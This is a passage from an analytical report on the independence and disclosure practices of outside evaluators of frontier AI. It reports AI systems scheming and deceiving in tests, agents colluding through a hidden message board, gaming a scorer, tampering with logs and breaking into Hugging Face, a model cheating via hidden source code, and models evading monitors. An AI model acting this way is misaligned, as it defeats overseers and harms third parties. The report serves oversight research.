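But a pollution reading is much easier to check than an AI safety finding. A second team can test the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment, and the law sets the limit. Two competent evaluators may get different results from the same model because they use different instructions and tools. Paying auditors for accuracy would be hard on a question such as whether a model is likely to deceive its developer, because there is no agreed right answer to check their findings against.

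In Gujarat, between 34 and 42 audit firms took part each year, and all could do roughly the same job. AI has only a few evaluators, with different specialities, so assigning them at random could send a biological weapons question to a team that studies deception. There is also no evidence that AI evaluators invent results, as many of the Gujarat auditors apparently did.

The Gujarat regulator could also punish polluters. When its own inspectors found a plant more than ten times over the pollution limit, it warned the plant of closure or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases. More truthful audits might have changed little without that threat. The experiment measured what auditors told a regulator, so it does not show whether they would have been as frank with the public.

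### Who pays AI evaluators?

Evaluators limit developers' financial influence in different ways. METR takes no money from AI companies. It was once willing to accept donations from their employees if the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. It now refuses donations that employees of leading AI companies make or direct. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

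Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that clients should pay evaluators a fair market price until the field develops better arrangements. Apollo refuses work if the pay depends on the result, takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and removes staff from evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. According to the marketing agency Stan Ventures, OpenAI pays its assessors with money or subsidised computing and says that the payment never depends on whether the results are favourable.

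Such rules prevent a company from buying a particular conclusion, but they do not address repeat business, which gave Gujarat's auditors a reason to build a reputation for leniency. METR avoids the fee, but its donors still have influence and developers still control its access.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes something closer to the Gujarat reform. AI companies would pay into a common fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the initial money. The companies would then have less power to reward a lenient evaluator, as long as they did not control the fund's spending. The risk that they would control it is real, because the Forum is their own industry body.

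A common fund would also leave the developer free to choose its evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results, which leaves those decisions to the developer. Copying the central feature of the Gujarat reform would require someone else to choose the evaluator and the developer to grant it access. The evaluator need not be chosen at random or replaced every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as an embedded evaluator does. A second evaluator could then repeat an unannounced sample of the tests.

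### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, shows how an evaluator can publish unwelcome conclusions while depending on the companies' cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how their staff used the models.

METR studied what the agents could do, whether they might try to cause harm, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected this to become substantially more plausible within months.

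The findings must have been unwelcome to every company, but several features of the process made them easier to publish. The report covered a period rather than a single model, so a bad result did not threaten a particular launch. It also covered four companies, so none had to face the bad news alone. The companies could keep certain private facts out of the public version, but METR wrote the conclusions.

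To persuade companies to take part, METR offered them a "silent exit", which let them withdraw without METR telling the public. The offer made taking part less risky, and some companies might have refused without it. But it also made it easier for a company to avoid a bad report. If a company withdrew whenever METR found a problem, the public would not see METR's honest report.

Readers know that the four companies in the report did not leave, but they cannot tell whether a missing company declined, was never invited, or left after seeing something it did not like. The four may therefore look better than the industry as a whole. The possibility of an exit could also affect the report on a company that stays, because an evaluator that wants to keep all its participants has a reason to soften its wording.

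METR acknowledged that its working relationships with the companies affected some of its judgements. Few organisations admit this, and doing so helps readers weigh the report. An evaluator that wants to stay on good terms with a company would normally be more lenient, so readers have more reason to doubt METR's reassuring conclusions than its alarming ones.

The companies influenced the evidence too. METR drew partly on incidents the companies had reported to it privately, and on their statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

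### Rules on conflicts of interest

METR's policy tells staff to write down any potential conflict of interest and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read about it would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes this test in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* and doubts that the field as a whole would pass it.

The AI Evaluator Forum has also published minimum conditions for independent evaluations, known as AEF-1, in which it asks whether anyone working on an evaluation is currently employed by the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) points out that someone who left the company last month, or is negotiating a job there, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually look further back. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, asks authors about competing interests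 in the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman's examples are real. When METR assessed Anthropic's AI research in autumn 2026, one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the form recorded no simultaneous employment. Another METR researcher worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, soon after leaving that company, and the report's checklist did not mention this. METR disclosed the job talks alongside its assessment of Anthropic, so readers could take them into account. But disclosure does not remove the temptation to go easy on a prospective employer, and METR could have taken the evaluator off the project.

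An evaluator may face the opposite temptation if one of the developer's competitors has invested in it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of the embedded evaluators at OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns a stake, one of Goodfire's investors could benefit from harsh findings about OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not bar it from evaluating OpenAI. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

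Most of these gaps have simple remedies, such as asking about the past four years and about pending job offers. An evaluator's hope of being invited back is harder to deal with. Every evaluator has this hope, so a disclosure form cannot show which of them it influences. This is a stronger reason than any individual's job history to take the choice of evaluator away from the developer.

### The charge that evaluators form one network

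Some critics object less to particular conflicts of interest than to the community that evaluators come from. Many evaluators have received money from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put large sums into preventing AI catastrophes. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the leading companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

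Bass (2026), a commentator on X, goes further and alleges that METR is in effect on Anthropic's payroll. Bass argues that METR belongs to an "ideological monoculture" and relies on money from Good Ventures, a foundation whose Anthropic shares have supposedly grown to more than $7.7 billion. If the figures are right, some donors to AI safety benefit when Anthropic does well, but this would not mean that Anthropic pays METR. METR's published list of supporters does not name Good Ventures, although the list is incomplete and includes pooled funds that pass on other people's donations.

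METR told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials gave the broader defence that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at leading developers are well suited to evaluating their models. Former employees are also sometimes critical of their old employer. Barnes, who founded METR after three years at OpenAI, told TIME she had been one of the most openly critical employees there.

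Bak-Coleman anticipates such replies and answers that individual intentions are irrelevant, because the public has to trust the whole arrangement. That is a fair point about trust, but it doesn't settle whether the findings are wrong, or in which direction. Financial ties to AI companies should make evaluators too lenient, while a shared belief that AI may destroy humanity should make them too alarmed. Critics who make both charges need to explain which effect is stronger. METR's published work contains both alarming and reassuring conclusions.

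The more serious problem with a single network is that its members may miss the same things. Suppose two evaluators, like the one in the invented example, each detect 60% of grave problems and publish all they find. If both report nothing, the chance of a grave problem falls to about 4% when they work independently. It stays at 9%, the same as with one evaluator, when shared training, methods and assumptions make them overlook exactly the same problems.

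Evaluators from outside the present network would therefore be useful even if everyone in it were honest. Olson reports that several people with Washington connections are considering starting their own organisations, and established firms such as the defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluate AI systems for clients. These evaluators may have different blind spots, but if the developer chooses and pays them, they will face the same temptation as the auditors in Gujarat.

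## What have developers and outside evaluators disclosed so far?

The system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, included a warning from Apollo Research. Apollo had tested an early version of the model and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, either to customers or internally. The tests put the model in situations where deceiving people would help it achieve goals it had been given, and it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo thought it unsafe to use. In some tests it tried to write self-copying malware, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself, although Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice.

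Anthropic wrote that it had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests of early versions. It attributed much of the problem to a training fault that also made the model too willing to follow harmful instructions, and it corrected the fault before release. It judged the finished model acceptable but conceded that the model might still behave similarly if someone strongly pushed it towards a goal.

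The evaluator and the developer, Anthropic, had both found the problem, and Anthropic published both judgements. It deserves some credit for this, since few companies publish advice not to use their product. But the warning was about a version that Anthropic had already replaced, which made it easier to publish than a warning about the model on sale. Anthropic also didn't publish the advice against internal use until it released the finished model, too late for anyone outside the company to ask whether it was following that advice.

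### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face became public through the company's own *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. It says the company detected the break-in earlier that week, when software that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged a suspicious pattern. The attacker had uploaded a dataset that ran hidden code on one of the company's machines. Over a weekend, the attacker collected credentials, moved further into the network and reached some internal datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that the attacker had altered the public models on its site.

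The company's staff used AI agents to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models refused the job because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker, so the staff used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. They concluded that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. They fixed the flaw, informed law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens, but they did not know which model had been used in the attack or who was running it.

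On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack on Hugging Face as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. The source of the attack was still unknown at that point. OpenAI then acknowledged that its models were responsible.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The activity that led to the attack begins at OpenAI |
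| 8 July | OpenAI's agents set up a shared message board during a cybersecurity test |
| 11 July | The agents begin attacking Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, without knowing the source |
| Before 28 July | OpenAI acknowledges that its models were responsible |
| 29 July | Researchers from METR and Redwood Research arrive at OpenAI |
| Early August | OpenAI staff describe earlier incidents at the Black Hat security conference |
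| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation; OpenAI's technical report is also public |
| 22 October | METR reports new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring |

The public learned of the July break-in at Hugging Face five days after it began. OpenAI did not disclose until August the earlier activity, which dated back to May and included a compromise of its own infrastructure. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to detect and understand what had happened. Even so, Hugging Face could publish without asking OpenAI because it had its own evidence of the attack, but nobody outside OpenAI could have reported a problem that stayed on OpenAI's machines.

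The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release. It would therefore have had no system card.

### What METR's investigation added

Hugging Face had records of what the agents did to its network. OpenAI had records of what the agents wrote to themselves and one another, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used to explain how the attack came about.

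The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to break into software through a particular weakness and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all downloaded software packages through the same internal service. Agents stuck on impossible tasks noticed traces of other agents there and began leaving messages in the service's storage. About 1,200 agents eventually joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

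Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way, so hundreds of them looked for ways to replace the target software, tamper with the logs or interfere with the scoring. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check they were trying to defeat, so the agents could have just submitted the flags.

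This account differs from the first public explanation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, summarising OpenAI's admission, described agents that broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. If that had been the main motive, hiding the answers better might have done much to prevent another attack. METR points to more causes, including the impossible tasks, the shared package service and the agents' readiness to work together on cheating. Some agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task.

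Repeat visits allowed the investigators to correct mistakes. They at first thought "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. Their report would have been less accurate if they had made only the single two-day visit they originally planned.

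But METR could not check everything that OpenAI told the public. The agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents, how OpenAI conducted its own investigation, and its planned repairs. METR also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication. Outside researchers described the agents' behaviour, but the public still depended largely on OpenAI, advised by the security firm CrowdStrike, to explain why its safeguards had failed and whether the repairs would work.

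METR also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had affected some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, although it stood by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticized OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes. The comparison is fair on scope, because an accident board would not normally leave the operator's repairs out of its inquiry.

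Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave a blunter personal view of the attack's severity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published on Planned Obsolescence. Its subtitle calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had begun to examine its agents' written reasoning, tool use and actions much more closely. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise shows that OpenAI's description of its improvements was not enough to establish that the monitoring was secure. It does not show that the August changes had failed, since a better monitor can still have vulnerabilities.

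### OpenAI's six further incidents

In September 2026, as Curi reported, OpenAI identified six more incidents and offered its voluntary framework for reporting such events. The disclosure made it harder to treat the Hugging Face attack as a freak event. However, the list does not show how many other events OpenAI considered and left out, or how close those came to being included.

The framework's reporting deadlines are self-imposed, unlike those in some laws, and their value depends on when the company starts counting. In the Hugging Face case, it could have started in May, with the first related activity; on 8 July, when the agents began to communicate; on 11 July, when the agents attacked another company; or only when OpenAI's staff realised that their own agents were responsible. A company that starts counting once it has classified an event as serious can meet every deadline and still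 inform the public months late.

The outside evaluator METR also documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, according to The Decoder. After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that companies systematically log incidents in which agents clearly violate their users' or developers' intentions, and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation. Such a log would at least let readers ask how six incidents had been chosen and from how many.

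### What Anthropic reported about its own controls

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its second risk report that one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests, had had a gap that no one at the company noticed for eleven months. The discovery led Anthropic to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The revised rating was still no higher than "low", but people who had relied on the earlier assessment had been relying on a filter that did not work as described.

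Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) highlighted two other disclosures. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also revealed that it had an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one, and that it had no plans to release it. In both cases, the developer volunteered information that outsiders could not easily have found themselves.

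Even when a developer is candid about its evidence, its conclusions may not follow, and outside review of Anthropic's risk report came slowly. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep it to its public mission, had the power to request an external review of the report but had not used it. METR reviewed two sections anyway. Its review of the misalignment section appeared 67 days after the risk report, and its review of the section on automated research appeared after 83 days. Major models were arriving roughly every 110 days, so the wait for the second review was about three quarters of the usual gap between models.

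Outside review has changed what Anthropic publishes. After METR criticised the company's February report on automated research, Anthropic planned changes to the public version, and METR updated its review to reflect them. METR published both reviews, with an appendix explaining the differences, so readers can see its original objections. Readers would not have seen them if METR had sent its criticism privately and published only a final, friendlier version.

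### How fast is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR's assessment of November 2026 dealt with a different kind of finding. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, a company may have less time to notice and correct a dangerous model before the next one arrives. Anthropic's policy therefore sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company would meet this threshold if its models' capabilities were improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if this was plausibly because of AI rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

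METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask to try the unreleased models. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen before and since October 2025.

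Anthropic had made its own estimate in August. The public version of its risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read the private version, which was less certain.

| Source | Estimated speed-up | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | |
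| Anthropic's private report, August | Just under 2 | More likely too high than too low, but more than 2 was plausible |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 | |
| METR's overall judgement, October | About 2 | Neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised the team |
| METR's analysis of the capabilities index | 1.9 | 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8; between 1.1 and 2.9 under other methods |
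| The same analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 | |

METR and Anthropic both thought that AI was making Anthropic's research much faster and that nobody could measure the effect precisely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, said in reply to the November assessment that he had reached many of the same conclusions.

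METR and Anthropic differed over what to tell the public about the threshold. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by the time of the August report, while Anthropic had told readers that it had not yet reached a factor of two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This is a good criticism, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but a reader who sees "not yet" will assume the threshold is still some way off. By early November, Anthropic was warning investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded that the company had already crossed it.

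The choice of baseline could still affect whether Anthropic crossed its threshold. The threshold uses the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI made much difference, whereas METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. Twice the average rate would be less than twice the fastest rate, so METR's main estimate does not by itself prove that Anthropic crossed the threshold. Brinsa also notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

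The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree about AI's share.

### How serious is a doubling?

Cotra argues that a doubling is more serious than it sounds. In a simple model, a developer's progress comes from using more computing power in training and finding better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.

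Researchers need both their own labour, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *C*, to find better methods. If these matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(*LC*). Without extra computing power, doubling that rate therefore takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. On these assumptions, AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers four to nine times as productive. Cotra thinks the true figure may now be about ten, because researchers have already made the easiest discoveries and each new one takes more work.

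The result depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5 (discovery proportional to *L*^0.7 × *C*^0.3), the required increase would be only about 2.7 to 4.8 times. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People are not good at judging their own productivity, and a researcher who writes code in an hour may still have to wait a week for an experiment to run.

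People who accept the same measurement can disagree about how serious it is. METR judged that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low. Cotra considers the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, mainly because of what could happen if the acceleration continues. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result and wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the companies had already been saying much the same thing.

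### Can readers check the published findings?

The November assessment also shows that an evaluator may be able to publish a conclusion but not the reasons for it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up their work. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

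Outside access still gave the public new information. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could explain the rise in scores as a single jump, followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of unreleased models made that explanation much less plausible. Anthropic allowed METR to publish those scores, so readers could check at least part of the argument.

METR's reports open with a statement about redactions, which helps readers decide how much to trust each report. In the Hugging Face report, METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the text described. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR's private report had contained more than a hundred, so METR paraphrased the rest and marked the paraphrases. For the November assessment, METR included a table of the important evidence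 it could and could not discuss.

METR's November assessment describes its scope and conclusions clearly, but readers cannot follow much of its reasoning. The Hugging Face report's reasoning is easier to follow because it explains how the agents' plans developed and quotes from their messages. The report's main weakness is its narrow scope. A redaction statement would not reveal that weakness, because OpenAI had no need to redact findings on questions that METR had not been allowed to investigate.

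Findings also lose some detail when they reach a wider audience. The summary of an Associated Press story in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is METR's central estimate, but someone who read only the summary would not know that METR considered 1.3 times possible, or that Anthropic had withheld most of the best evidence.

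### Do companies act on outside findings?

In November 2026, the Belfer Center published *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in which Stephen Casper and three co-authors studied what usually happens after an outside evaluator publishes bad news. A few well-known cases cannot show this, so they collected 449 reports on leading AI models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings.

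Fewer than half of the findings were warnings about a particular product. The researchers selected 211 that reported a problem with an identifiable model or developer and might count as a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. They then searched for a public response from the company. They counted a response only if it was a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding.

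The researchers found that companies had publicly documented an adequate response to only 25 of the 179 findings, leaving 154 (86%) without one. Governments did not do much better. Of the 211 findings, 40 had influenced policy in some documented way, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on, because a company might fix a problem quietly or include the fix in a larger update without crediting the evaluator. For example, OpenAI's general statement that government testing had led to concrete improvements would not meet the definition unless OpenAI said which finding had led to which improvement. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 154 findings they quietly dealt with, but if it was half, they would have left 77 of the 179 unaddressed, or 43%.

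Even so, the lack of a public response matters, because an evaluator who receives no answer does not know whether to keep warning people, and customers cannot tell whether the model they use still has the flaw. Companies can respond without revealing much. In October 2025, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, along with details of what OpenAI had done in response. A statement like this lets readers see which advice the company took.

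The definition could also be too generous when a company announces a safeguard in response to a finding but doesn't let anyone test whether it works. METR found new holes in OpenAI's monitoring two months after the company had described its improvements, which shows why a documented response still needs checking. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on oversight of industries such as food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

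### Findings that never became public

All these cases, and all 1,120 findings in the Belfer Center study, were published. But a developer may discover a problem and tell nobody. An evaluator may find one under a contract that forbids publication, or leave it out of its report to protect its relationship with the company. No public count includes these findings, and there is no reason to think they resemble the published ones.

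Findings that stay private could bias the Belfer Center's result in either direction. Some stay private because the company fixed the problem promptly and the evaluator saw no need to write about it, which would mean companies respond more often than the study suggests. Others may stay private because the company did not want to fix the problem or admit to it, which would mean companies respond less often. The study's sample also consists of reports by outside bodies, so it could miss a public warning that appears only in a developer's system card, as Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 did.

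Biologists sometimes estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second catch. If the catches contain *a* and *b* fish, and *m* fish are in both, the lake holds roughly *ab*/*m* fish. The same formula could give a rough estimate of how many serious safety problems have not been published. If a developer publishes 12 problems with its models and an evaluator publishes 10, of which 4 are the same, the formula gives a total of 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. The two lists contain 18 different problems, so about 12 would remain unpublished.

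The method works only if the two lists are independent, and developers can prevent that. Suppose there are 30 problems, but the developer withholds 15 and stops the evaluator from publishing them too. Of the other 15, the developer publishes 12 and the evaluator publishes 10, with 8 in common. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The two lists contain 14 different problems, so the public record looks almost complete even though more than half are missing. Close agreement between a developer and an evaluator is therefore weak evidence of openness if one of them can block what the other publishes.

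For similar reasons, the number of published problems is a poor guide to which company is safest. Anthropic appears often in the public record partly because it writes long risk reports and lets METR examine its work. A company that published little and allowed no outside evaluation could have worse problems that the public never learned about. Counting every disclosure against the company that made it gives other companies a reason not to disclose.

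Evaluators can also be slow to report their own security incidents. METR had two notable ones in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later they systematically probed METR's systems. METR described both incidents at the end of August and said it believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information. Because METR holds confidential material from several developers, both the public and the developers have an interest in hearing about such incidents promptly.

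Developers were the first to publish in several of the cases here, including the warning about Claude Opus 4, the gap in Anthropic's classifier and OpenAI's six further incidents. They had the information first and controlled its release, so this is not good evidence that they are more open than evaluators. The main exception is the Hugging Face attack, where the victim had its own logs and no contract that required OpenAI's permission to speak.

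## Who decides what an outside evaluator may publish?

Hugging Face could publish because it hadn't promised OpenAI anything. An outside evaluator usually has to sign a contract to see unreleased models and private records, and that contract largely determines how much of what it learns can be made public.

Even without a clause that forbids unfavorable findings, a developer can influence a report by choosing who investigates, what they examine, which facts they may cite and which passages to cut before publication. Each of these powers also has a legitimate use, so outsiders find it hard to tell when a developer is misusing one.

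### What the contract terms do

In the earlier example, an evaluator notices in a developer's logs that an unreleased model has been editing the script that monitors it. Several ordinary contract terms could keep the public from hearing about this.

The developer's influence begins before the evaluation starts. Under Transluce's agreement for its pilot at OpenAI, OpenAI must approve the embedded staff and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such checks are reasonable for people who will work with unreleased models, because someone who steals information or later joins a rival could do a lot of damage. But a developer could also reject the only person who knows how to spot tampered logs, and nobody would learn what that person would have found. Transluce will report which of its requests for access OpenAI declined, and it could also report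 staff rejections without naming the people involved.

Limits on subject matter keep a short project manageable and protect unrelated secrets. They can also prevent an evaluator from examining the problem, as when METR's agreed scope after the Hugging Face attack left out OpenAI's earlier incidents. Some limits, such as the ban on Transluce publishing results about OpenAI's internal-only models, apply only to publication.

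Embedded evaluators also learn things from talking with staff. An engineer might mention over lunch that the team switched off a monitor for two weeks. Mowshowitz quotes the rule that Apollo Research accepted at OpenAI for such cases. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless Apollo can confirm it independently or OpenAI formally attests that it is true. The rule has a sensible purpose, since the engineer may have misremembered, and staff would talk less if any remark could end up in a public report. But if no record of the switch-off survives, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to attest. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

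Developers usually read a draft before publication. They can catch factual errors and accidental leaks, and they may need time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it. If a developer dislikes the draft, its options depend on whether it has a right of review or a right of approval. A right of review only lets it comment, although an evaluator who hopes to work with the developer again may soften a sentence to avoid an argument. Under a right of approval, the developer can suppress the finding about the edited script by doing nothing, because the evaluator cannot publish until it agrees.

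A right of redaction lets the developer remove passages, including those that explain how it trains its models or how to defeat its monitors. But the same details often support the finding. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a person with knowledge of past dealings with AI companies said that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to judging a model's risk. If a report says that a model tampered with its monitor but omits the log entries, the dates and the model's name, readers will have little more reason to believe it than a rumour.

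The contract may provide a way to settle disputes. Transluce, for example, must first go to its contact at OpenAI, and can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A senior person may overrule an overcautious lawyer, but appeals take time, and every stage is inside OpenAI's own structure.

An evaluator's main protection against these powers is the right to tell the public what the developer refused or removed and how that affects the conclusions. This does an honest developer little harm, because it reveals no secrets, and it gives any developer a reason to redact sparingly. But readers may not be able to tell whether the missing evidence would have made them more or less worried. Some redactions are also hard to describe without revealing what they hide, as METR found when it assessed Anthropic's research in autumn 2026.

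### How the terms have changed since 2023

METR tested GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to publish what it found, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. By 2025, METR was publishing its own reports, but sometimes only with the developer's permission. For example, it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

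Lawyers can check for trade secrets, but communications staff normally protect a company's reputation, so their involvement suggests that the review covers more than confidentiality. Still, OpenAI let METR report that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. A right of approval therefore doesn't always keep an embarrassing result from being published, but the public can read only the posts that OpenAI approved.

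Under a different arrangement in 2025, Anthropic asked a small team at METR to comment publicly on the argument in an Anthropic report and on the company's planned redactions. The report argued that there was very little risk of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models sabotaging work in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. From 20 August, the team could read both the full text and the redacted version.

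METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR assessed Anthropic's redactions. The team considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had struck a fair balance with society's interest in transparency, and whether anything missing mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were fairly small and covered technical details, such as how Anthropic filters its training data. METR agreed that publishing these details could plausibly have helped competitors.

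METR did recommend one change, that Anthropic summarise what it had removed. METR's view of Opus 4's abilities rested partly on a private estimate of how much more effective computing power Anthropic had used for this model than for an earlier one. (Effective computing power also counts improvements in training methods.) Anthropic kept the figure secret but stated in the public report that it had shared an estimate with METR. Readers therefore knew where important evidence was missing and that an outsider who had seen it considered the omission appropriate.

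METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could have taught the model to make its reasoning look innocent. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Evaluators need the right to ask follow-up questions because a developer can sincerely attest to something that is wrong.

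To check for misrepresentations, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on Slack, its internal messaging system, and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR completed only one interview before publishing and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

Anthropic still had the right to review METR's text under their confidentiality agreement, though it made no changes. METR had an "informal understanding" that Anthropic would check for confidential information and not judge the conclusions. This arrangement worked well for a review that agreed the risk was low, but it would have been weak protection if the conclusions had been alarming.

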